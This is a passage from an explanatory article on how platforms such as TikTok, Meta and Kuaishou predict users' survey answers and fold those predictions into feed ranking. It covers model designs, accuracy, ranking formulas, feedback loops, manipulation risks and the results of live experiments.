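An average also hides disagreement. If half of all users call a post bad, the public may be divided over it, or nobody may be sure. A majority could also push down posts that matter mainly to a minority. One safeguard is to demote a post only if users who usually disagree with each other all object to it. Some evidence supports this approach. Facebook found in 2022 that it could identify low-quality content by adding up, for each account, the negative reactions from a diverse set of users.

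Most posts receive no answers, and few receive enough to average directly. Even with 20 answers, split evenly, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. A platform therefore needs a model whether it wants a quality score for each post or predictions for individual users, but for a quality score it can pool the answers of everyone who rated similar posts.

### Four ways to build the model

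TikTok, Meta and Kuaishou have published designs that differ mainly in how closely they tie the survey model to the existing ranking system.

| Model | What it predicts | What it builds on | Does its prediction enter the ranking score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | The chance of each answer option | Data on the user, video and author | Yes |
| Meta, "return for more posts like this" | The chance of "likely" or "very likely" | Mainly predictions of engagement | Yes |
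| Meta, "match your interests" | The chance that the video matches | The main ranking model's predictions, plus new features | Yes |
| Kuaishou | Which of two videos would satisfy the user more | The main ranking model's internal data | No, Kuaishou uses it only in training |

TikTok uses one network for all its surveys. Three shared layers condense the inputs into 512, then 256, then 128 numbers. The network then splits into branches, called heads, each of which gives the probability of one answer option. One head predicts "I don't like it". Others predict the reasons users can select after calling a video inappropriate, such as sexually suggestive, hateful or violent content. Sharing most of the network helps with rare answers, because a head with few examples can use patterns learned from more common answers.

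Yu and colleagues then added a part that multiplies each shared layer's output by numbers computed from the user's language, region and device and the identities of the user, video and author. They also added a part that adjusts the output of the last shared layer. The table compares the network before and after these changes, and neither version corrects for nonresponse. The per-user AUC measures how well the model orders the videos that one person saw. It uses likes, shares and saves for the satisfaction survey, and dislikes and reports for the other two.

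| Survey | AUC before | AUC after | Per-user AUC before | Per-user AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.742 | 0.772 | 0.700 | 0.712 |
| Sexual content | 0.753 | 0.796 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| Inappropriate content | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.699 | 0.700 |

The ordinary AUC rose much more than the per-user AUC. A model can raise the ordinary AUC by learning that people in one region complain more than people in another, but this doesn't help it choose between two videos for the same person. Much of the improvement in ordinary AUC probably came from telling users apart, though the two measures use different outcomes and so aren't strictly comparable. The per-user figures are more relevant to ranking a feed, and they are lower throughout.

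Meta's models are much smaller, because they start from predictions that the ranking system makes anyway. For the question about returning, Bakhshi and colleagues use logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability:

z = b + (w₁ × feature 1) + (w₂ × feature 2) + …

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The features include the predicted probabilities of various kinds of engagement, facts about the video, the user's past interactions and signs of negative feedback. Suppose, with invented weights, that z = 0.5 + 3 × P(like) − 2 × P(skip). A video with a 30% chance of a like and a 20% chance of a skip has z = 1.0, so the predicted chance of a yes is 73%. If the chance of a like is 10% and the chance of a skip is 60%, z is −0.4 and the predicted chance of a yes is 40%. Such a model has few weights, so tens of thousands of answers can be enough to train it.

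The disadvantage is that the model can only use the information in its features. Bakhshi and colleagues value their question because the answers share little information with engagement, yet they predict the answers largely from engagement, so the predictions miss the part of an answer that is unrelated to the features. If a viewer enjoys a video about street fights but has decided to stop watching them, her answer will reflect that decision, but the prediction for her next street-fight video probably won't unless she has also begun to skip or hide such videos. The improvement in predicting who returns the next day came from real answers, so predicted answers may well help less.

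Meta's model for Reels works on the same principle. Meta trains a small extra layer on the main ranking model's predictions and on new features that describe user behaviour, content and interests. Meta says the design lets engineers see which factors contribute to a match. That is hard to do with a large network.

Kuaishou wanted its ranking model to learn from survey answers as they arrive, instead of training a separate model offline and attaching it later. The difficulty is that reactions such as watching and liking vastly outnumber survey answers and would drown them out. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* describes a solution with several parts:

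1. The main network learns from behaviour which of two videos a user prefers.
2. A separate branch learns from the survey which of two videos satisfied users more. It can read the main network's internal data but cannot change the main network.
3. An extra training signal passes the survey branch's lessons to the main network. For each pair of a satisfying and an unsatisfying video, it raises the first and lowers the second. It pushes hardest when the main network separates the two less clearly than the survey branch does.
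4. When Kuaishou ranks videos for a user, it uses only the main network's score.

The extra signal adapts direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse responses. As a result, the ranking formula contains no predicted answer that engineers could inspect or give more weight. Kuaishou would have to change the training to make satisfaction count for more.

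On held-out answers, Kuaishou's method put a satisfying video first 47.7% of the time in one part of the app and 51.1% in another, compared with 46.9% and 48.1% for the best rival method. The lead in the first part may be meaningless, because the researchers may have averaged over only 32 users. All six hit rates reported there for two of the rivals are multiples of 1/32, as an average over 32 users would be. In that case, a single user would account for about 3 percentage points, which is more than the 0.8-point lead.

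### What the accuracy figures mean

One platform at the 2023 workshop reported that its survey models typically reach a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, though it could do better in some cases. At that correlation, the predictions account for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in answers.

A quality score that correlates only weakly with individual answers can still be useful for ranking. Suppose users answer favourably 60% of the time for half of all posts and 40% of the time for the other half. A score that perfectly separates the two kinds of post has a correlation of 0.2 with individual answers. If a company uses it to guess one person's answer, it will be right only 60% of the time. But if the company replaces 1,000 views of the worse posts with views of the better ones, it can expect 200 more favourable answers. A poor model could also produce a correlation of 0.2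 if the share of favourable answers varied greatly from post to post, so the correlation alone doesn't show how much the model could improve.

TikTok's AUC figures look far better than a correlation of 0.2 partly because AUC and correlation are different measures. A common simplifying assumption is that the model's scores for yes and no answers follow two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, an AUC of 0.78 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48 if half of all answers are yes, but only about 0.15 if 2% are, as may be the case for complaints about inappropriate videos.

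Meta reports that its Reels model reached 71.5% accuracy, compared with 59.5% for the company's earlier rule for guessing users' interests. Precision rose from 48.3% to 63.2%, and recall, the share of all true matches found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Because the comparison is with that earlier rule, these gains do not measure how much surveys add to a good model of likes and watch time.

These figures are enough to work out something Meta leaves out. For both the old rule and the new model, they fit together only if users counted about 39% of videos as matching their interests. Out of 1,000 rated videos, the results would then be roughly as follows:

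| | Old rule | Survey model | Answering "no" every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches found | 178 | 260 | 0 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 | 393 |
| Videos wrongly marked as matches | 190 | 152 | 0 |
| Correct in total | 595 | 715 | 607 |

The old rule was therefore slightly less accurate than assuming that no video matches anyone's interests. The survey model is about 11 percentage points more accurate than that assumption, but more than a third of the videos it marks as matches are not matches.

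A platform can do better by acting only on confident predictions. Users said they would return for 80% of the videos that Bakhshi and colleagues' model scored above 0.76. Even for the lowest-scoring videos, those below 0.38, the researchers aimed for only 60% precision, at which four in ten predictions of an unfavourable answer would still be wrong.

Accuracy also varies with the subject and the user. Several platforms at the workshop found that the same model performed differently on subjects such as cats and politics. What someone thinks of a cat video probably depends mostly on the video and on how much they like cats, which is clear from years of viewing history. Opinions of a political post depend on the viewer's politics, which the platform may know only for people who engage with such posts.

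Countries differ for similar reasons, and because answers are scarce in many of them. Meta's question about returning for more posts drew an average of about 3,500 answers in each of 18 countries, or fewer than 180 per topic if divided among 20 topics. A model can fill the gaps with patterns from elsewhere, but those patterns will cause errors if, for example, Brazilians and Germans judge jokes about politicians differently. Translation can add to the problem, since a phrase such as "worth your time" may imply a higher standard in one language than in another. Meta had its questions translated back into the original language to check for such shifts in meaning.

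For its 2019 question about the quality of comments, Facebook compared predictions with answers in 20 countries. According to leaked documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues, models based on the survey "performed well" in languages other than English. That result may not apply to whether a post is good for the world, because opinions on that probably vary more between countries than opinions on whether a comment is an insult. Workshop participants suggested collecting more answers where the model is weak. To find its weaknesses, a company has to measure accuracy separately for each topic and country, since a model trained mostly on entertainment can fail completely on politics and still have a good overall score.

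### People forecasting their own ratings

Even a well-trained model may miss things that people know about their own tastes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, tested this on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site run by a research lab at the University of Minnesota. From March 2023 to May 2024, the site asked members to guess how they would rate films they had not seen. Members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts. Of their 26,020 guesses, 551, from 277 members, were followed at least a day later by a rating of the film.

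The researchers compared these guesses with the site's own predictions and with recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings. The strongest recommender combined all the other forecasts with facts about the film and the member.

| Forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Average error (stars) | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
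| Combined recommender | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| MovieLens's prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

Adding the guess to the combined recommender cut its squared error by 26%, so people knew something the data did not contain. They might have disliked the trailer, or loved a director's earlier films without rating them.

Members could have given a rating close to their guess just to be consistent. To test this, the researchers looked at 238 films that members had rated earlier, typically about four years before, and then reported as unseen. The guesses could not have influenced these earlier ratings, but still correlated with them at 0.67. On these films, however, the recommenders did as well or better, at 0.69 to 0.73. Most of the films were old and popular, and the members who had rated them were among the site's heaviest users, so the recommenders had plenty of data. The members' advantage was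 larger for films with few ratings.

Another concern is that people mostly watch films they expect to like. Members later rated 10.2% of the films they had expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had expected to give one star. Weighting the sample to correct for this did not remove the members' lead.

The last column of the table matters most for a feed, because a feed has to put items in order. In that column, the members clearly beat MovieLens's own predictions, but their lead over the trained recommenders was small enough to be due to chance. Only 77 members had rated enough films for this comparison, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

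A social media platform could hardly collect such forecasts. People can judge a two-hour film from its title and poster, but they have to watch most of a ten-second video to have an opinion, and a feed has to rank hundreds of candidates at once. Members' earlier guesses about other films also didn't make up for a missing guess about the film being predicted. This is discouraging for survey models, which have to make predictions from answers about other posts.

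When members in the same study rated a film twice, typically three years apart, the two ratings correlated at 0.86, so unreliable ratings explain little of the recommenders' error. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Bakhshi and colleagues report such a test for their surveys. If people answered the same question about the same video quite differently a day later, no model could predict their answers well, and a correlation of 0.2 might be close to the best possible. Asking a few thousand users twice would show whether this is the case.

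### Language models as raters

A language model can judge a post without any survey answers, which makes it attractive where answers are scarce. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) mention Facebook's "good for the world" survey as an example of feedback too limited in scale for a ranking system to optimise easily. They started instead from a survey instrument that political scientists use to measure anti-democratic attitudes. Its eight variables include hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and distrust of other people.

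The researchers turned each variable into instructions for rating a post. Human coders followed the instructions first and agreed closely with one another (0.895 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then gave similar instructions to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and added up its eight ratings of each post to get a single score. These scores correlated at 0.75 with the human ratings. In an experiment with American partisans, ranking posts by these scores reduced hostility towards the other party about as much as ranking them by the human ratings.

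The figure of 0.75 can't be compared with the 0.2 for survey models, because Jia and colleagues' coders applied detailed definitions to political posts, while survey respondents give quick opinions about anything in their feeds. GPT-4 also estimated whether a post promotes certain attitudes, not whether users would object to it, and many users might enjoy a post that scores badly. The score is the same for every viewer, so the method could be adapted to "good for the world", but somebody would first have to define what is good for the world in enough detail for coders to agree. A company that wrote such a definition could no longer attribute its demotions to its users.

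Microsoft has used a similar approach in Bing's system for recommending web pages, which has an index of more than 200 billion pages. The system had learned only from clicks and was prone to recommending clickbait. *Analyzing User Preferences and Quality Improvement on Bing's WebPage Recommendation Experience* (2024) reports that the team improved the ranking with quality labels written by language models. Participants at the 2023 workshop had already expected such labels to be cheaper and faster to produce than human ones.

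### Language models as stand-ins for users

A more ambitious idea is to describe a user to a language model and ask how that person would answer. Published tests of this have had mixed results, and most used general opinion surveys rather than questions about posts.

*LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025) found that language models with no survey data to learn from were slightly less accurate than random forests, an older machine-learning method, trained on real answers. The language models' accuracy also varied between demographic groups. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 on questions about gender, politics and religion. The models matched a person's exact answer 28% to 41% of the time. With the answers reduced to two options, where random guessing would give 50%, they matched 67% to 73% of the time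 on politics but only 52% to 59% on religion. Newer models are much more capable, so these percentages may be out of date.

Even stronger models seem to overstate how well people's identity predicts their attitudes. Chen (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared answers from four models, ranging from a small one to a frontier model, with real people's answers to surveys of American social attitudes and of values around the world. All four models greatly overstated this link for nearly every combination of question and group. They also produced divisions between groups that do not exist among real people.

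Exaggerating the differences between groups would be a serious error in a feed. Suppose 55% of older users and 45% of younger ones would call a certain kind of post bad for the world. A model might instead predict 90% and 10%, and the platform would then hide the posts from nearly all older users and show them to nearly all younger ones. Users' later behaviour would reflect what they had been shown, so the platform could mistake that behaviour for evidence that the prediction was right.

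Learning from a person's own answers should reduce the stereotyping. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adapts a language model to each person using their answers to earlier questions, then predicts their answers to new ones. To avoid storing a whole model per person, it first trains a shared adjustment on everybody's answers, then adds a small correction for each person. The correction uses as few as 2,048 numbers for each part of the model that it changes, compared with 524,288 in an earlier method. Li and colleagues report that their predictions are at least as accurate as the earlier method's.

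The survey datasets they used have 20 to 40 answers per person, far more than a feed can collect. At Kuaishou's rates, an average user would have to watch at least 200,000 videos to give 20 answers. At 100 videos a day, that would take more than five years, and the user's tastes would have changed by then.

Language models are more promising as a source of features. A new post has no survey answers and little engagement, but a language model can immediately rate how hostile, informative or misleading it seems. A survey model could take these ratings as inputs and learn from real answers how much each one matters to different users. Researchers could use held-out answers to test whether the ratings improve the predictions, and the model would give less weight to stereotyped ratings that did not match what people said. Meta says it is exploring language models for its Reels survey system, but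 has not yet published results.

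## How predicted answers change the ranking

In 2021, Gupta wrote that Facebook would aim to move posts higher in the feed if they resembled those people called worth their time, and closer to the bottom if they resembled those they did not. How far a post moves depends on the ranking formula. TikTok and Meta have published the form of their formulas, but not the weights.

### A term in the value formula

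TikTok adds its predictions to the value formula at the ranking stage, before it picks the eight to ten videos it will send to the user. Yu and colleagues give the formula as:

score = sum of (weight × predicted chance of a survey answer) + score from other predictions

The other predictions include the chances of a like and a follow. Each survey answer has its own weight. An answer such as "I don't like it" needs a negative weight for the formula to push disliked videos down.

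Suppose, with invented numbers, that "I don't like it" has a weight of −2 and "sexually suggestive" a weight of −5. One video scores 1.00 on the other predictions and has a 10% chance of being disliked and a 2% chance of being called sexually suggestive. Its final score is 1.00 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.70. A second video starts at 0.80 and has a 3% chance of being disliked, so its final score is 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74 and it overtakes the first.

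Every difference between predictions affects this score, even one between 50% and 55%, which may be mostly error.

### Boosts and demotions beyond a threshold

Meta's rule for its "return for more posts like this" question ignores predictions in the middle. Bakhshi and colleagues change a video's score only if the predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 0.76 or below 0.38:

final score = base score + boost − demotion

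boost = α if the prediction is above 0.76, otherwise 0

demotion = β × (0.38 − prediction) if the prediction is below 0.38, otherwise 0

Suppose that α is 0.05 and β is 0.5, and that three videos compete for the top of the feed:

| Video | Base score | Predicted answer | Change | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank | 1.00 | 0.30 | −0.5 × (0.38 − 0.30) = −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Football clip | 0.97 | 0.55 | None | 0.97 |
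| Bicycle repair | 0.93 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.98 |

The order reverses, but only because the base scores were close. If the repair video's base score had been 0.85, its final score would have been 0.90 and it would have stayed last.

The boost is all or nothing. Videos at 0.77 and 0.99 both get the full 0.05, while a video at 0.75 gets none. The demotion grows gradually as the prediction falls below the demotion threshold, so a video at 0.37 loses only 0.005. This is useful because the model is wrong more often about demotions than about boosts, and its common mistakes just below the threshold have little effect.

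A threshold also makes it more important that predictions aren't too high or too low overall. If they are all 6% too high, a video that should score 0.73 scores 0.77 and receives the full boost.

Meta treats its predictions about viewers' interests in Reels similarly. It writes that videos with high predictions get "a modest boost" and that it demotes those with low ones, but it gives no formula.

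### Few strong demotions or many weak ones

In Meta's rule, the threshold determines how many videos the company demotes, and β determines how far they fall. In 2020, Facebook faced the same choice between breadth and strength, and found that strong demotion reduced sessions while weaker demotion of more posts did not.

A model is usually most accurate about the posts it rates worst. Suppose it flags 100 posts as bad, and is right about 80% of the worst 20 and half of the rest. A company that demotes only the worst 20 will demote 16 bad posts and 4 harmless ones. If it demotes all 100, it will demote 56 bad posts and 44 harmless ones, so the demotion has to be small to avoid penalizing the harmless posts heavily.

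Weak demotion has little effect on posts that are far ahead of their rivals. With the numbers above, Meta's rule can take at most 0.19 off a score (0.5 × 0.38). If a viral video scores 2.00 and the next video scores 1.00, the viral video stays on top however bad its predicted answer is. Multiplying its score by 0.4 would lower it to 0.80. A platform that wants to demote its most engaging posts therefore needs either a large subtraction or a penalty that grows with the score.

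The better choice also depends on the kind of harm. A single video of a fatal accident can upset someone, so it makes sense to demote a few such videos strongly. Clickbait is mostly a nuisance when there is a lot of it, and weakly demoting many clickbait posts can reduce how much of it people see without hiding any post completely.

### Choosing which posts to consider

These rules can only reorder the posts that reach the ranking stage. If the earlier stages pick 100 celebrity clips for someone who would rather learn to repair a bicycle, a survey term can put the best of those clips first, but it can't add a repair video.

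*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google used predicted answers before ranking, in a system that nominates candidates. When a recommendation earns a high reward, the system becomes more likely to nominate similar items to similar users. The reward had depended only on engagement. The researchers multiplied it by the predicted chance that the user would rate the item four or five out of five in a satisfaction survey.

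Plain multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. The researchers got better results by setting the reward to zero whenever the prediction was no higher than 0.75. If the engagement reward were simply minutes watched, the two versions would compare as follows:

| Video | Minutes watched | Predicted chance of satisfaction | Reward, plain multiplication | Reward with the cut-off |
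|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and mediocre | 20 | 0.60 | 12 | 0 |
| Short and good | 10 | 0.90 | 9 | 9 |

With plain multiplication, the mediocre video still ranks higher because it is long. The cut-off is stricter than Meta's rule, which does not penalize a video with a prediction of 0.60.

At the early stage, Meta uses its predictions about interests in two ways. It reorders each user's profile of inferred interests, so a person who watches a lot of celebrity gossip but says gardening videos match their interests should get more gardening candidates. It also trains the models that search for candidates to imitate the survey model's predictions. This lets the survey affect far more videos, but the search models learn from predictions instead of survey answers, so they copy the survey model's mistakes and add their own.

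Kuaishou goes further by using survey answers to train the ranking model itself, so its formula has no separate survey term to adjust.

### How companies set the weights

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, write that employees usually choose the weights by hand, drawing on experiments, user surveys and their own judgment. The researchers also work out which weights would be best for users in a simple model with one user and two competing items, one of which the user would value more on reflection. If producers don't try to manipulate the ranking, the best weight for a signal is proportional to:

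value-faithfulness / variance

Value-faithfulness is how much more likely the user is to take an action, such as a like, on the better item than on the worse one. Variance is how much the prediction of that action would change if the company trained its model on a different sample of data.

Milli and colleagues weight behaviours such as clicks and likes by the ratio of value-faithfulness to variance, and the same reasoning suggests why a predicted survey answer may deserve only a modest weight. Suppose likes have a value-faithfulness of 0.10 and a variance of 0.01, while survey answers have 0.20 and 0.04. The ratios are 10 and 5, so the survey answer should get half the weight of a like although it is twice as faithful. If collecting four times as many answers cut the variance to 0.01, the survey answer's ratio would rise to 20 and it should get twice the weight of a like. Collecting more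 answers can therefore matter as much as finding a better question.

To use the formula, a company has to know what users value on reflection, which it can't observe. If it chose the weight that produced the most favourable survey answers, it would keep increasing the weight until the answers stopped improving, regardless of the effect on anything else. It needs another measure to decide how much engagement to give up for better answers.

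That measure is usually retention. A company can record it for every user, including those who ignore surveys, and executives already treat it as a goal. Meta reports that every deployed use of its interest predictions improved its top-level retention metric. Yu and colleagues check retention with long-running holdouts, and write that favourable answers to TikTok's satisfaction survey correlate strongly with the number of daily users.

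Companies don't know which ranking weights maximise retention, and according to Cunningham and colleagues, they have no agreed method for finding them. Experiments have to be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations. Ten weights with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, and a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of terms. Companies can also compare users in existing data, but people whose feeds contain more of one kind of post may differ in other ways that affect whether they return.

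If retention decides, a survey question gets little weight unless acting on its answers brings people back, however sincere the answers are.

### Counting engagement twice

The value formula already rewards a high predicted chance of a like. If the survey model also uses that chance as an input, as Meta's models do, a higher chance raises the post's score both directly and through the predicted survey answer.

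Suppose a like has a weight of 1 in the base score, and the survey model adds 0.5 to its predicted answer for each 1.0 increase in the chance of a like. If the predicted answer has a weight of 0.4, the total weight of a like is 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. The company has increased the weight of likes by 20%, perhaps unintentionally. Meta's thresholds limit this, because a slightly higher chance of a like doesn't change the survey model's effect on a video's score if the predicted answer stays between 0.38 and 0.76.

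Survey answers may show that a company should give likes more weight or penalize skips more. But if a survey model were just a weighted sum of engagement predictions, the company could use the survey to choose new weights for its value formula and get exactly the same ranking without running the model.

Neither Bakhshi and colleagues nor Meta's post about Reels reports a comparison with a feed that only has adjusted engagement weights.

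Double counting also complicates the formula for the best weights, which assumes that errors in different predictions are unrelated. If a survey model relies on the predicted chance of a like, an error in that prediction will affect both the like term and the survey term.

### Answers only about what the feed shows

Once predicted answers affect the ranking, they also affect which posts users can be asked about. A post that the model wrongly demotes gets fewer views, and so fewer survey answers that could correct the mistake.

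At Kuaishou's rates, a million views produce at most 100 answers. If demotion cuts a type of video from a million views a day to 100,000, it will get about 10 answers a day, and the margin of error will grow from about 10 percentage points to about 31. Disliked videos probably get even fewer answers, because Kuaishou doesn't survey people who swipe away immediately.

The people who still see the video are also unrepresentative of all users. Suppose 30% of all users would rate it favourably, but the ranking now shows it mainly to people whose tastes resemble those of its fans, and 70% of them would. A model trained on the new answers may predict higher ratings for users in general, causing the video to be recommended widely again until the bad ratings return. A model with enough data about each viewer can avoid this, but most users have never answered a survey.

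Frequent retraining can speed up both mistakes and their correction. In the Google experiment, new interactions entered the training data within 24 hours, but Christakopoulou and colleagues did not test how this affected later survey answers. Yu and colleagues call their framework "exposure-debiased", but the correction they describe is for users who don't respond, not for videos the feed doesn't show.

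A platform could reduce the problem by turning off the survey term for a small random share of views and asking the same survey question about the posts shown in them. Many companies already keep holdout groups, so they would mainly have to survey the users in those groups and add their answers to the training data.

### Creators adapt to what the feed rewards

Creators don't see predicted answers, but they see which of their posts reach people. There is good evidence that they respond to engagement weights. After Facebook changed its weights in 2018, political parties in the European Union told the company that the new ranking had forced them to be more negative, according to a leaked document that Milli and colleagues quote. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, warned that the change encouraged people to produce divisive content.

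These papers contain no comparable evidence for survey terms. In principle, survey terms should be harder to exploit, since the straightforward way to get better answers is to make videos that people rate more highly. But creators can also try to influence the model's inputs. If the model has learned that likes go with favourable answers, begging for likes will raise the predicted answer even if viewers think no better of the video. Retraining on new answers should gradually remove this advantage, whereas it would persist under a fixed weight on likes. Creators could also ask viewers to choose the top rating if a survey appears, much as many already ask for likes.

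In Milli and colleagues' model, manipulation doesn't hurt users. Both producers put the same effort into it, so their efforts cancel out and only the producers are worse off. This result depends on manipulation being equally hard for both producers and not changing the value of what they make. In practice, dishonest publishers can attract clicks more easily than honest ones.

Ordinary experiments are bad at detecting how creators respond to a new ranking. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* reports that Kuaishou tested its method on 5.1% of its traffic for seven days. A creator who lost half of their views in that group would have lost about 2.6% of their views overall, and hardly any creators would notice or respond to that in a week. If Kuaishou applied the same ranking to everyone, the creator would lose half of their views and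 have a strong reason to change what they make.

### Organised groups

Some users try to change what other people see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had interacted with posts, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. The participants came from Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, so the share among all users may be quite different. People who do this may have good motives. The researchers describe campaigns to promote work by marginalised authors, and show in a simulation with book data that such a campaign can improve recommendations for readers with niche tastes.

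Surveys are harder to manipulate than buttons because the platform chooses whom to ask. Suppose 1,000 people organise against a video that 100,000 others have seen. They can all report it, but if the platform shows a survey on 0.5% of views, only about five of them will get one.

The group's five answers can still matter because its members always respond and most people don't. The other viewers will receive about 500 surveys and, at a 2% response rate, return 10. The group then supplies a third of the answers despite accounting for only 1% of the views.

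Inverse propensity weighting can solve this problem if the group's members answer every survey they get. The platform can learn that they do and count each of their answers once and every other answer 50 times, which reduces the group's share to 1%. But if they normally ignore surveys and answer only about their target, their response rates look like everyone else's, and the group's share stays at one third.

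A survey model also learns from answers about many other videos, so five hostile answers about one video should change its predictions very little. The group could probably influence the model's inputs more easily. Meta's model for the "return for more posts like this" question uses signs of negative feedback, so a group could try to lower the predicted answer by hiding or reporting videos, without answering any surveys. Cunningham and colleagues report that some platforms limit coordinated abuse by capping the influence of such signals or giving users trust scores.

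These sources contain evidence of organised manipulation of reports, blocks and engagement, but none documents a campaign to sway survey answers. None of the companies has published a test of how well its survey model would withstand such a campaign.

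## What experiments on live feeds have found

Meta, TikTok and Kuaishou have published results from live tests of their survey models. In each case, users gave better survey answers or less negative feedback. None of the companies reported a loss of retention, but the gains were tiny. Ranking experiments have also rarely changed people's satisfaction with a platform, let alone their satisfaction with life.

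### Tests at Meta, TikTok and Kuaishou

Meta tested its model of viewers' interests on more than 10 million users. High ratings in the interest survey rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and "integrity violations", Meta's term for problems such as rule-breaking posts, fell by 0.34%. Meta also claims that retention improved, but doesn't say by how much. It gives no margins of error for any of these results and doesn't say how long the test ran.

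In the data Meta used to check the model, about 39% of videos matched the viewer's interests. If the same was true of the old feed, the 5.4% increase in ratings would raise the share only to about 41%, or two more matching videos in every hundred.

Bakhshi and colleagues give more detail about their 14-day test of the "return for more posts like this" question:

| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
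|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | ±0.11 |
| All negative feedback | −1.527 | ±0.095 |
| "Not interested" clicks | −2.6 | ±1.3 |

The paper labels these figures as percentages in the heading above them but as percentage points in the note below. Percentages are much more likely. The number of sessions per user is a count, so it can't change by percentage points, and reported content could fall by 1.36 points only if users had been reporting at least 1.36% of what they saw. As a percentage, the change in sessions is about three extra sessions for every 10,000, with a margin of error from less than one to nearly six.

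After TikTok launched its survey model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and "inappropriate" answers in the survey by 2.06%. Yu and colleagues also tested improvements to the model separately. The upgraded prediction network reduced "inappropriate" answers by 0.58% and dislikes by 0.81%, while correcting for nonresponse reduced "inappropriate" answers by 3.53%. The correction alone appears to have reduced "inappropriate" answers more than the whole model did at launch. The tests may have used different baselines, or chance may have affected the figures considerably, but readers can't tell which without sample sizes or margins of error.

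Kuaishou ran its test for seven days in two parts of its app. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% in one and 0.53% in the other, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by about half a percent, and users forwarded about 2% more videos. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* interprets the extra time in the app as a sign of "sustained user value rather than short-term behavioral optimization". A week is too short to support that, and the increase in watch time could also mean that the feed had simply become better at holding attention.

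### A model trained on a button and judged by surveys

In 2022, Facebook tested adding predictions of dislikes to its ranking. It trained the prediction model on light negative feedback, such as clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post, and used surveys to judge the result, reversing the usual roles of surveys and buttons. According to leaked documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, ratings for helping people understand political issues by 3.9%, and ratings for leading to useful political discussions by 4.3%. "Viral inflammatory content" became 8 to 10% less common.

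This is good evidence that the model improved how people saw their feeds, because it had not been trained to predict the survey answers. It also suggests that a company could get some of the benefits of survey ranking without a survey model. The 3.3% gain is not much smaller than the 5.4% Meta later achieved on Reels by training on survey answers directly, although the two tests used different questions and different kinds of posts.

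Facebook's signal based on negative reactions from a diverse set of users also improved answers to "Is this high quality?" by more than 2% compared with the control group.

### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

Independent researchers can't change a platform's ranking formula, but they can collect the posts it picks. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets in random order, without knowing which feed each tweet came from.

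The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings vary. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about the other party (0.17).

Participants still slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets the preference was reversed, by 0.18. Engagement was thus a reasonable guide to what people wanted in general but a poor one for politics. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests a possible explanation, which is that Democrats on X reply to posts that conflict with their values and the algorithm learns from the replies to show them more such posts. The researchers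 have not yet tested whether the replies cause the pattern.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same tweets, usually about twenty. For each tweet, they had asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like it, and scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility between parties than the engagement-ranked feed.

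But nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side. When tweets were ranked by what each reader wanted to see, a Democrat's feed had fewer tweets attacking Democrats but about as many attacking Republicans. The drop in partisanship similarly came from showing fewer tweets from the other side. Milli and colleagues also found no significant difference between this feed and the engagement-ranked one in how readers felt about either party.

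The researchers avoided much of this problem with a small change to the method. When several tweets had the same score, they chose those without hostility towards a political group instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The change works because a three-point scale produces many ties, but the researchers, not the users, decided how to break them.

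The third feed was an exploratory simulation, and nobody used it on Twitter. The researchers had only about twenty tweets to choose from for each person, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A real platform could choose from thousands, including civil posts by political opponents, so the effect could be larger or different in kind. However, the researchers knew each participant's actual answer, while a platform would have to predict it. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

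### From better posts to better lives

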